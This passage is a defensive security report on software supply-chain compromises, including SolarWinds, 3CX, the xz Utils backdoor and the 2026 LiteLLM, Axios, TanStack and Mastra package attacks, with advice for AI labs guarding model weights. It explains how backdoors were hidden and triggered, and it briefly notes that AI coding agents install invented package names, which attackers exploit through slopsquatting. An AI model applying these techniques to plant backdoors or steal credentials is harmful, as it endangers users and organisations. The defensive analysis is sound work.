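In each of these cases, someone other than the supplier discovered the compromise. FireEye found the SolarWinds compromise by investigating an unfamiliar phone linked to an employee's account. The security company Morphisec and Cisco independently found the CCleaner backdoor while working with customers, about four weeks after its release (Cisco Talos, 2017). Kaspersky found the compromised ASUS updater only after that operation had ended, and the DAEMON Tools malware after about a month.

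Galea said that 3CX had received an antivirus alert about its own app but didn't pursue it at once because such alerts were too common. The company then checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus engines, and none flagged it. According to SecurityWeek's *Cascading Supply Chain Attack*, the compromise came to light after customers complained that security products were flagging the app. Kaspersky had already opened a case on 21 March about a file that turned out to be Gopuram, but did not yet know of any connection with 3CX.

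The X_TRADER compromise was the hardest to find. Google's researchers noticed in February 2022 that hackers were using Trading Technologies' website to attack visitors, but they were apparently unaware that the site also offered an infected installer. Mandiant found the installer only by working backwards from 3CX, and told Trading Technologies in April 2023, about 17 months after the attackers signed it. If the attackers had not gone after 3CX's customers, the installer might never have been found.

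This is a reason to distrust any estimate of how common such operations are. In *Batten Down Your Packages*, Google's guidance on supply-chain attacks, Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) judge that tampering with a company's source code or updates is still rare, and that the few cases since the start of 2025 were mostly espionage against deliberately narrow targets. But they can count only the cases that somebody found, and narrow operations are the easiest to miss. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of noticing an implant, an operation with 18,000 recipients is almost certain to be noticed, while one with 97 has a 9% chance. The known cases therefore probably include too many large operations and too few small ones, by an unknown amount.

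### After a supplier reports a breach

The lab should first preserve evidence. It should disconnect the affected machines from the network but leave them running, because parts of CCleaner's second stage existed only in memory and would have disappeared when the computer shut down. Investigators can then copy the memory and disk, but they should also keep the most important machines. Gopuram encrypted its main file with a different key on every computer, so researchers found it hard to decrypt without the machine itself.

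At the same time, somebody has to stop the automatic deletion of logs, including those that the login service and cloud companies hold. SolarWinds' customers learned in December 2020 about malicious updates that had begun in March. A customer who kept logs for 90 days had already lost roughly the first six months. A lab should keep at least a year of logs for the systems that can reach its weights, in a place where an intruder on those systems can't delete them.

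The next task is to find every copy of the product, including on test machines and employees' laptops. The lab should search by product, version and signing certificate as well as by published hash, because a single hash can miss some copies. 3CX and Symantec gave different hashes for X_TRADER installers with the same file name, and the ASUS attackers made more than 200 versions of their malware.

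The lab then hunts for follow-on access. Investigators start from each affected machine and examine everything it could reach from the day the product arrived, since an intruder may have moved on and deleted the original implant, as the SVR routinely did. They look for new accounts, newly registered phones, unrecognised scheduled tasks, and logins from unfamiliar devices. They also look for files with familiar names in the wrong place. The 3CX attackers put their MsMpEng.exe in a Windows system folder where Microsoft doesn't keep the real one. Vanderlee and Carrera also advise checking for unexplained changes to build settings and for old access keys being used from new locations.

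After that, the lab replaces every credential that an affected machine held or could have captured, such as passwords, access tokens, signing keys and open login sessions. Staff should make these changes from clean machines after cutting off the access they know about, because an intruder who is still watching their computers will get the new passwords too. If the intruder is actively copying data, the lab should replace the credentials immediately, even though it may have to replace them again later.

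Short-lived credentials limit the damage but don't replace this step. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend that developers' access tokens expire within seven days, but the 3CX attackers used their stolen login within two days.

The lab should also erase and reinstall the affected machines instead of just updating the product. Avast and Cisco Talos disagreed about this in 2017, and Cisco Talos was right to recommend restoring or reinstalling, because an update removes the altered program but not whatever the attackers installed through it. Reinstalling a few hundred laptops might disrupt a lab's work for a week, but leaving an intruder in place would be much worse.

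Meanwhile the lab should press the supplier to say whether investigators have obtained the attackers' server, which dates its records cover, and whether the lab's domain or addresses appear in them. If the supplier has no such records, not hearing from it is no evidence that the lab is safe. Trading Technologies, for instance, told Zero Day that it had switched off the systems behind X_TRADER in 2020 and couldn't simply go back and inspect them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that when Mandiant announced its findings, its technology chief, Charles Carmakal, warned that there were "very likely other victims out there that don't yet know".

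The best evidence that a lab escaped the later malware is a complete record of the affected machines' outgoing connections, because in these cases that malware had to arrive over the network. The operators could hardly have sent anything to a server that had no route to the internet, either directly or through another machine. The record is harder to interpret when a server did have a route, because malware can use the same sites as the lab's staff. The 3CX malware looked up its instructions on GitHub, which a lab's programmers use all day, so investigators would have to check which program made each connection.

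Even a thorough search may find nothing because investigators don't yet know what to look for. The lab should keep the evidence and search it again whenever new technical details appear. SolarWinds was still revising its account of the intrusion five months after FireEye's discovery.

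## Accepting code from open-source maintainers: the xz Utils backdoor

In the cases covered so far, intruders broke into a supplier and published malware in its name. The people behind the xz Utils backdoor didn't have to break in, because the project's maintainer gave them the right to publish releases. xz Utils compresses files, and its library, liblzma, lets other programs do the same. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on the project.

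### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the takeover from public emails and code changes. In October 2021 a programmer using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, and he went on to contribute useful work. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the first suspicious change under his username to November 2021, but it is uncertain whether that change was related to the backdoor.

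From April 2022, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list about slow progress. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Kumar called for a new maintainer, and Ens suggested that Collin hand over one of his two projects. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan, who had been helping him privately, as "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The attackers probably invented Kumar and Ens to pressure Collin.

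By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 he published his first release. For the next eleven months his releases seemed ordinary. During that time he had OSS-Fuzz, Google's free automated testing service, send him xz bug reports. He also switched off a feature that the backdoor would later need, but only in those tests.

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained the backdoor, on 24 February 2024. The backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, so he gave a false explanation for the errors and released a repaired backdoor in version 5.6.1 on 9 March. He lobbied Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new versions, while accounts with no other history did the same at Debian.

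### How a compression library reached the login service

Developers record every change to xz in a public Git repository. For each release the maintainer also publishes an archive of the source code, and many Linux distributions built xz from that archive. Collin's own account, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both malicious archives. The backdoor worked in five steps:

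1. Jia Tan hid the malicious program in the public repository, inside two files that looked like test data. A compression tool needs deliberately damaged files for its tests, and reviewers can't read such files as they read source code.
2. He put the trigger, a few extra lines in a build script, only in the archives. Without the trigger, the test files did nothing.
3. When someone built a Debian or Red Hat-style package for ordinary 64-bit Intel or AMD processors, the script extracted the malicious program and added it to liblzma.
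4. The library then reached sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to Linux servers remotely. sshd doesn't need liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises a server's programs. The modified sshd loaded a systemd library, which loaded liblzma.
5. As sshd started, the malicious code replaced a function that checks login keys. It could then run a command hidden in a login attempt, before anyone had logged in.

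The encyclopedia article *XZ Utils backdoor* explains that only the holder of a particular private key could send such a command. In this respect the backdoor resembled the altered constant in Juniper's firewalls.

### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small differences in performance and needed a machine with little else running, according to his post quoted in *Tar Trap Caught*. He noticed that logins through sshd were using a lot of processor time. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new library and 0.299 seconds without it. The malicious code was slow because it had to search lists of function names in memory.

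He had also seen the Valgrind errors. The delay disappeared when he started sshd from an ordinary terminal, apparently because the attackers had designed the backdoor to frustrate investigators. He first suspected Debian's package but traced the problem to the original archive. He warned Debian and other distributors privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day, less than five weeks after the release of 5.6.0.

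By then the bad versions were in Debian's testing and unstable branches, Fedora Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta, which are all for people who want new software early. Linux Compatible also lists a security update for Kali, a distribution for security testers. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had shipped the bad versions too, but their sshd did not load liblzma. The stable releases of Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux never included them.

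Ubuntu postponed a beta because it could not rule out that the backdoor had affected other packages during their builds. Red Hat reinstalled all its own machines that ran the affected Fedora versions. Debian went back to version 5.4.5, although Jia Tan was already the project's release manager when that version came out.

### The case for a state

The operation looks like the work of an intelligence service. The attackers spent more than two years on it without earning money from it, ran several false identities and built an implant that only they could use. Kaspersky considers the attack on the build process comparable only to the SolarWinds compromise. It also found that the malicious changes came outside Jia Tan's usual working hours, possibly because a second person or team made them. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls the operation "a major nation-state attack" in *Backdoor in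 XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (Schneier on Security).

The evidence linking any particular state to the backdoor is very weak. In the mailing-list discussion *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), the programmer Alejandro Colomar counted the time zones in Jia Tan's changes. Of 690 time stamps, 676 matched China's time zone and 14 matched zones used in eastern Europe and the Middle East. Colomar suspected that the 14 came from visits to an intelligence agency. Joey Hess, another programmer, objected in the same discussion that Collin had entered many of those changes himself.

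Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) suggested, based on the commit times, that the working day started at noon UTC, which is 8 p.m. in China and 8 a.m. on the American east coast in summer. A programmer's own computer supplies these time stamps, so the attackers could have set them to anything.

A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that nothing yet showed whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible. A criminal group might also have had the patience, because access to a large share of the world's servers would be worth a fortune. A state is still the most likely culprit, but that judgement rests on the operation's style and cost, and is much weaker than the attribution of SolarWinds or 3CX.

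### Would more reviewers or more money have helped?

Signature checks could not have helped, because a trusted maintainer had signed the release. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each release, such as the maintainer, a distribution and an outside auditor. Jia Tan would then have had to compromise another approver or get the backdoor past one. But a project with one exhausted volunteer can't easily find two more reviewers, and these attackers had other identities they could have offered as reviewers.

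The reviewers would also have had to recognise the backdoor. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen, concludes that a diligent packager could not reasonably have done so. Jia Tan had added test files that no test used, but this looked like ordinary carelessness. The altered build script had the version number 30 instead of the genuine script's 3, which only a great expert might have questioned. Kekäläinen thinks another xz developer could have noticed the missing tests, so a second active maintainer would probably have been more useful than many occasional reviewers.

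Automated risk scores could help decide which projects need that second maintainer. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) gave xz the maximum score for how heavily essential Debian packages depend on it. However, xz was already known to be compromised when it was tested, and many harmless projects are just as important and understaffed.

Schneier argues that it is untenable for the internet to depend on unpaid and sometimes vulnerable volunteers. Payment might have given Collin time to clear the backlog that Kumar and Ens complained about, which would have removed their excuse, but he would still not have known who Jia Tan was. A funding scheme that rewarded productive contributors might have paid Jia Tan too. Collin has accepted donations since January 2025. It is still unclear whether projects with paid maintainers are harder to take over.

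### Comparing archives, builds and dependencies

Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the altered build script, but among many harmless differences. The archive for the later, clean version 5.8.1 contains a 26,434-line configuration script and dozens of other generated files that aren't in the repository. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* proposes making archives reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate one from the repository and check that the two copies match. PostgreSQL already does this.

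In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a Debian mailing-list discussion, one developer argued that if Debian had built from Git, the attackers would have put the trigger in the repository. They probably would have, but more people would then have had a chance to see it.

Ordinary reproducible builds would not have helped, because two people who built the same bad archive would have got the same bad library. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) instead compares a library built from Jia Tan's archive with one built from GitHub's copy of the repository. The two matched at first, because the backdoor didn't install itself on NixOS. When Malka changed a setting to activate it, the library from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. A lab that uses this check therefore has to build the package exactly as it does for its real servers.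 The check would still miss a backdoor whose trigger was in the repository, because both builds would include it.

On 29 February 2024, a programmer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, but distributions had not yet adopted it. According to Cox, the change would apparently have defeated the attack, even if nobody had detected the backdoor. One researcher speculated that the attackers hurried because they knew the change was coming. They might have found another route, though, because so many other programs use liblzma.

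### Automated and AI review

Researchers have since built tools to catch this kind of backdoor. *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) describes a 177-line program that records which files each stage of a build opens. With a rule that the compiler should not open test files, the program flagged exactly the two in which Jia Tan had hidden malicious code. The rule is sensible, but Pappas and Gazzillo wrote it knowing how the attack worked. Extending it to the configuration stage, which opens test files for legitimate reasons, would have produced dozens of false alarms.

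*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm if the new version makes an unusual combination of requests to the operating system that the old version didn't make. Lily caught backdoors in 90% of runs on individual code changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless changes and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases, so a distribution that checked 1,000 harmless releases once each could expect about 43 false alarms.

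The test set did not include xz, which would have been a hard case. Lily can detect a backdoor only if an input it tries triggers it, and it has practically no chance of generating a command signed with the attackers' private key. Kokkonis and colleagues name such cryptographic checks as a way to evade tools like theirs.

AI models can look for malicious code in a compiled program without waiting for the program to behave suspiciously. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) had models summarise the differences between two compiled versions of a program and judge whether the update was malicious. They tested this on software into which they had inserted malware themselves. In their best result, 98% of the alarms were correct, but the model missed 36% of the malicious updates. GPT-5 flagged the xz backdoor, but the smaller GPT-5 mini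 missed it when working from its own summaries.

GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since many public descriptions of the backdoor existed before its release. But these are 2025 models and current ones are much stronger, so a lab could probably do better now. AI review is also cheap enough to apply to every update, which was never realistic with human experts.

### Did openness work, or was it luck?

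Red Hat argues that the episode showed the strength of the open-source community. Freund had no special access to xz and didn't need anyone's permission to investigate. He could compare the archive with the repository, analyze the library and publish what he found. Kekäläinen argues that only open-source software can be trusted, because customers can't audit anything else. The SolarWinds case offers some support, since Volexity's early suspicions about Orion, a closed-source product, went unconfirmed for five months.

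Schneier stresses that the discovery was lucky and believes that similar operations have succeeded before (*XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier on Security, 2024). Kekäläinen agrees that without the delay the backdoor would probably have stayed hidden for months or years. Other people had seen the Valgrind errors, but Jia Tan had explained them away. If the backdoor had searched memory a little faster, Freund might have had no delay to investigate.

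The detection owed more to luck than to openness, though openness let one suspicious person quickly prove what had happened. The backdoor had been publicly available for five weeks before anyone found it. The distributions' routine practice of trying new versions on volunteers first also helped, because it kept the backdoor off most production servers long enough for someone to stumble on it. One failed operation is little evidence of how many others succeeded, in open or closed software.

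### What a lab should build, copy or remove

A company can impose rules that volunteers can't. NYKevin, a reader of the Linux news site LWN, points out in *Long battle* (2025) that an employer can require internal copies of code, review, a standard build system and a signing key available only to that system. A lab doesn't have the resources to do all this for every package, so it has to choose which measures to apply to which packages.

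| Choice | Best suited to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Anything a server doesn't need | Testing what breaks |
| Build from the public repository | Packages with high privileges on machines that hold weights | Running the builds and investigating differences |
| Copy and maintain internally | Small, slow-changing packages with one or two maintainers | Finding and applying security fixes |
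| Take from a stable distribution | Everything else | Relying on the distribution's checks |

Removing unneeded libraries should come first because it is permanent and makes the other tasks smaller. The lab should list every library that its login service loads, including indirect ones, and ask what each is for. On the servers that hold weights, the lab could run sshd without the systemd modification, as Arch and Gentoo did.

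Suppose, for illustration, that those servers contain 600 packages and one engineer can properly maintain 30. Maintaining them all would take 20 engineers. If the lab can remove 350 and take 190 from a stable distribution, two engineers can maintain the remaining 60. A lab that skips the removals will probably review all its packages badly.

For packages it builds itself, the lab should start from the repository and regenerate the build scripts instead of accepting the maintainer's copies. This also matters for Python packages. *Should any conclusions be drawn from the xz backdoor?*, a discussion among Python developers, notes that a ready-built package can have completely different contents from its public source.

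xz itself would have been a good candidate for an internal copy. File compression changes slowly, so a lab could have stayed on an old version for years and taken only the security fixes. The danger is that engineers copy a package and then forget about it. The copy will gradually collect known flaws, which attackers can exploit much more easily than they can plant a backdoor.

The lab also has to check old software. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found that several Debian images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software environments, still contained the xz backdoor. Debian declined to remove the images because it regarded them as historical artefacts. A lab should build its own base images and search its stored ones whenever a package turns out to be malicious.

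Finally, the lab can set an automatic alert for any release signed with a new key. For xz, the alert would have gone off when Jia Tan took over releases from Collin in March 2023, eleven months before the backdoor. The lab would have learned that a stranger now controlled a library inside its login service, and would have had time to copy the package or lend Collin an engineer. The alert would not have shown that anything was wrong, and it would miss attackers who hijack an existing maintainer's account and key.

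## Installing AI software packages: attacks on the Python stack and on AI labs

Jia Tan spent two years earning the right to publish xz releases. In 2026, other attackers gained the same access to popular packages much faster by stealing a maintainer's login or taking over a project's release system. Two of these attacks reached OpenAI, and one reportedly reached a contractor that several labs use.

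### What one install command does

A programmer who wants to use AI models from several companies might type "pip install litellm" to install LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs one interface to more than 100 models. The installer, pip, finds the newest version on PyPI and downloads it along with the packages it needs and the packages those need in turn. When a coding tool fetched LiteLLM automatically in March 2026, 77 indirect dependencies came with it, according to BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*. A project that uses a dozen such packages can easily end up with hundreds of dependencies, most of which nobody at the lab has heard of.

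Packages usually accept a range of versions for each package they depend on. In npm's notation, ^1.11.21 means version 1.11.21 or anything later below 2.0.0, so the installer can take 1.11.22 as soon as it is published. The same command can therefore install different code from one day to the next.

Installing a package can run some of its code immediately. An npm package can include a postinstall script, which runs when the download finishes. A Python package can run code while pip builds it, or install a .pth file, whose commands Python executes every time it starts. This code runs with the programmer's permissions, so it can read SSH keys, cloud passwords and repository tokens without exploiting any flaw. Credentials on a build server often give even more access.

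Attackers had used these weaknesses against AI software before. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch kept a genuine package of the same name on its own server, but pip installed the one from PyPI. For five days, people who used pip to install PyTorch's experimental Linux builds got malware that collected SSH keys and other files. In December 2024 attackers added code that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers to releases from Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition models. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook attributes that compromise to script injection in GitHub Actions, a service that runs projects' tests and builds. The attackers hid commands in text that the project's build script executed.

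### LiteLLM in March, and Mercor

The March attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a security tool made by Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when TeamPCP, the group later behind the TanStack attack, compromised Trivy. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build installed the newest Trivy every time without checking its hash, so it soon ran a malicious version.

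*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, reports that the malware found long-lived PyPI passwords in the environment that the scanner shared with the steps that publish releases. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. They did not need to change the project's source code.

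The second version included a .pth file, so its malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for data such as SSH keys, database passwords and credentials for the major clouds. It sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address LiteLLM did not own. But the malware had a bug. According to BestHub, the .pth file started another copy of Python, which read the same file and started another, until about 11,000 processes had frozen one victim's computer. An engineer at FutureSearch investigated the crash and found the malware.

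LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more reliable because it runs the registry and carried out the quarantine.

The install figures also show how many people install whatever version is newest. According to PyPI, LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. If 119,000 of those installs fetched a malicious version, 46% were not set to use a specific older version. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image specified exact versions.

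TeamPCP behaves like a criminal group. Akamai (2026) reports that the ransomware gang Vect announced a partnership with it soon after the LiteLLM attack.

One victim was Mercor, a data contractor whose customers included Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the attackers took four terabytes of data from the company, including material that referred to Meta's training methods, and that Meta suspended the partnership indefinitely. The size of the theft is uncertain, since this is a secondary account and gives lower figures for LiteLLM than the registry does. But the type of loss is plausible, because a contractor that holds no weights may still know how several competing labs train their models.

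### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

A week later, on 31 March, attackers published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers got access by deceiving a maintainer. They then used the maintainer's npm account to publish versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, according to The Hacker News (2026). Both versions depended on a new package called plain-crypto-js, which installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. Neither AWS nor OpenAI says how long the two versions were available or how many people installed them.

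The attackers probably worked for North Korea. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says* (2026) reports that Google blamed a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, while Microsoft blamed an overlapping group it calls Sapphire Sleet. AWS reached the same conclusion with medium confidence and thinks the motive was money. AWS also links the group to the September 2025 compromise of two other npm packages, debug and chalk. The security company Wiz estimates that this compromise affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

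One of the computers that downloaded the malicious Axios release was running the automated process that signs OpenAI's macOS apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that this process had access to the company's signing certificate and to its credentials for notarization, Apple's check on software from outside its app store. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, based on when the malware ran and when the certificate was loaded. It replaced the certificate anyway, and found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its systems, intellectual property or user data.

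OpenAI blamed two configuration mistakes. The process identified a component by a floating tag, which the component's owner can move to a different version, instead of by a hash of its exact contents. It also accepted packages no matter how new they were.

OpenAI's account implies a third weakness, which is that its signing process downloaded packages from a public registry when it had no need to. One machine could build the app from outside packages and pass the finished file to a second machine that only signs it. The Axios malware would then have run on a machine with no signing certificate to steal.

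### TanStack's valid provenance

OpenAI was still correcting these mistakes across the company when TeamPCP attacked TanStack on 11 May. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own investigation:

1. The attacker copied TanStack's public repository and proposed a harmless-looking change with malicious code hidden in it.
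2. GitHub Actions automatically ran that code with the project's own permissions, because of a risky setting called pull_request_target.
3. The code put malicious files in the project's cache, a store of components that later builds reuse to save time.
4. When maintainers approved some unrelated changes, the release process loaded the poisoned cache. The malware obtained a short-lived token for publishing to npm and used it.

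The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. The main package normally has about 12.7 million downloads a week, according to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026). Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the maintainers marked the versions as deprecated within the hour, which only warns people who install them, and npm removed the files later that evening.

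The malicious packages carried valid build provenance at SLSA Level 3, the highest build level. VentureBeat explains that the correct repository and release process produced them with a legitimate token. The provenance record was therefore accurate, but it did not cover whether the cached files were safe.

According to VentureBeat, the security company Snyk advises accepting releases only from a specific branch and release process, as well as a specific repository. That is sensible, but it would not have stopped this attack, which used the normal release process on the main branch. TanStack would have done better to keep strangers' code away from any cache its releases use. It could also have run its tests in a separate job without permission to publish, since the malware ran during the tests.

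Wiz attributes the attack to TeamPCP with high confidence, according to VentureBeat. The security company Socket suspects the same group, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026). Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a ransom case at another victim, which also suggests that criminals were behind the attack.

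### What TanStack's malware reached at AI labs

OpenAI, which hired an outside forensics firm to help, reported that the malware stole credentials from its code repositories through two employees' devices but took nothing else from the repositories. It also reported no sign of compromise in its production systems or intellectual property. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun setting its installers to refuse very new packages. That setting would have blocked the download, but the two devices did not have it yet.

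A nearly complete rollout can still leave a large risk. Suppose a lab has 5,000 laptops and 98% of them have the new setting. If each of the other 100 has a 1% chance of installing a bad release before the registry removes it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The TanStack malware also spread by using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of its victims' packages. These included JavaScript and Python client software from the French AI developer Mistral, which customers install to use its models. NewMaxx lists the affected Python version as mistralai 2.4.6, and a second *Security Update* (2026) from LiteLLM notes that the malware in that version ran as soon as a program loaded the package. These reports show that the attackers could publish software under Mistral's name, but they are not evidence that anyone reached its model weights or training systems.

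VentureBeat includes Anthropic in its list of affected labs because, in March 2026, the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in an npm package. No attacker was involved. Separately, the TanStack malware copied settings files, which can contain passwords for other services, from AI coding tools such as Claude Code.

### Mastra in June

Mastra is a set of npm packages for building AI agents. On 17 June 2026 attackers used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 140 of them, according to Microsoft (2026). The only change in the main package was a new dependency called easy-day-js, an imitation of the popular date library dayjs.

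The attackers had published a harmless version of easy-day-js, 1.11.21, on the morning of 16 June. Eighteen hours later they released 1.11.22, which added a malicious postinstall script, and within another twenty minutes they published the Mastra packages. Those packages specified the version range ^1.11.21, so npm installed the malicious 1.11.22, while a reviewer who looked up 1.11.21 would have found clean code.

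The malware sent back information about each computer and checked browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The attackers then installed another backdoor on the machines that interested them, much as in the 3CX and CCleaner cases. Microsoft attributes the operation to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence, partly because the group had used the same backdoor and servers before. Microsoft's timeline ends when the packages were published, so it doesn't show how long they were available or how many people installed them.

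Provenance was more useful here than in the TanStack case. Mastra's automated system had published every earlier version of the main package, but a person uploaded the compromised version by hand, from an account with an anonymous email address. Microsoft discovered the compromise through that difference. A lab can have its installer reject a new version of a package if it lacks the provenance that earlier versions had, though the lab should expect some false alarms when maintainers publish an urgent fix by hand.

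### LiteLLM again in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM introduced isolated build environments and short-lived publishing credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains how an attacker got around these improvements. On 27 May an employee accidentally put the master key to an experimental system for AI agents in a public repository. The company noticed and overwrote the file, but never revoked the key.

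On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system contained a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's organisation, though it needed only permission to propose code changes. The attacker used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens. On 21 October the attacker redirected the release process to a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen.

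LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway. An AI lab that requires two people to approve its releases should also require two people to change that requirement.

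LiteLLM said its own release process "built, signed and published" the malicious version. PyPI offered the release for about 1 hour 43 minutes, and the infected Docker images stayed up for roughly an hour longer. If people installed it at the same rate as the malicious versions in March, PyPI delivered about 80,000 copies. The real number could be quite different, partly because the March attack may have led some customers to specify exact versions.

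The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes the attacker as unknown. A second attack on the same package is only weak evidence that TeamPCP returned. The attacker mainly looked for keys to paid AI models, which suggests a financial motive but does not identify a group.

### How long should a lab wait?

Many installers can block packages younger than a chosen age, and PyPI gives three days as an example. The table compares three days with how long each malicious release was public before somebody reported or exposed it.

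| Release | Attacker | Time before a report or exposure | Would three days have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | TeamPCP | About 20 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unknown | 26 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | TeamPCP | 1 hour 19 minutes | Yes |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Unknown, possibly a state | 34 days | No |
| SolarWinds' Orion, 2020 | Russia's SVR | More than 8 months | No |

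A three-day wait is about 28 times as long as PyPI took to quarantine the March release. Even a one-day wait would have blocked all three fast attacks. A lab would have had to wait five weeks before installing a new version to avoid the xz backdoor, and until the end of the year to avoid the first infected version of Orion. Delays that long would leave too many known flaws unfixed.

Waiting therefore protects against attackers who want quick results, but not against those who can stay quiet. Some state attackers are in the first group. Sapphire Sleet works for a government, but it steals cryptocurrency and moves quickly, so a waiting period is a good defence against it. A state that wants a lab's weights has good reason to be patient.

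Even fast attackers may become harder to catch. The LiteLLM malware crashed a victim's computer in March, and InfoQ reports that the TanStack malware could have gone unnoticed for far longer if it hadn't broken the project's tests. More careful attackers would have avoided both mistakes. AWS also describes packages that contain nothing malicious when published but fetch instructions from a server the attacker controls. The attacker can change those instructions months later, after any waiting period has ended.

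Waiting to install new releases would probably help overall even if everyone did it, because researchers would have more time to find malware first. Security companies examine new packages without waiting for customers to install them, and an outside researcher reported the October release to LiteLLM. Waiting might not work against malware that is noticed only after it runs on victims' machines, since nobody would install the release early and discover the problem.

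Urgent security fixes should still skip the waiting period, and PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating packages, already exempt them by default. For packages on servers that hold model weights, a lab could reasonably wait several weeks to install new features but install security fixes within days.

### Controls on what gets installed

A lab should enforce the waiting period centrally, because if each laptop has its own setting, some will always lack it. It can do this by running an internal mirror (its own server of approved packages) and blocking direct downloads from PyPI and npm. The mirror also protects against slopsquatting, in which attackers register package names that AI coding assistants have invented. AWS expects slopsquatting to become more dangerous as agents install packages with little human review. If the mirror records which outside source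 each package should come from, it also prevents mix-ups like torchtriton.

After an attack, a lab can also use the mirror's download log to find which machines received the bad version. But a mirror that automatically copies every new release passes on the malware, so the waiting period has to apply before a package enters the mirror. Docker images need the same treatment as Python and npm packages.

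The next control is a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. The installer then rejects anything else. PyPI warns that version numbers without hashes are not enough. Build tools and scanners need the same protection as the product, because LiteLLM's attackers got in through a scanner. A lock file does not protect a programmer who is updating it or starting a new project, so the lab still needs the waiting period.

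Microsoft also recommends turning off npm's install scripts, which would have stopped Mastra's malware from starting during installation. Some legitimate packages need these scripts to compile code, so the lab can keep a short list of exceptions. Blocking install scripts is less effective for Python, where it would not have stopped LiteLLM's .pth file, which ran when Python started, or the malicious Mistral package, which ran when a program loaded it. A lab can therefore test new packages in an isolated environment with no real credentials, though AWS warns that some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is in such an environment.

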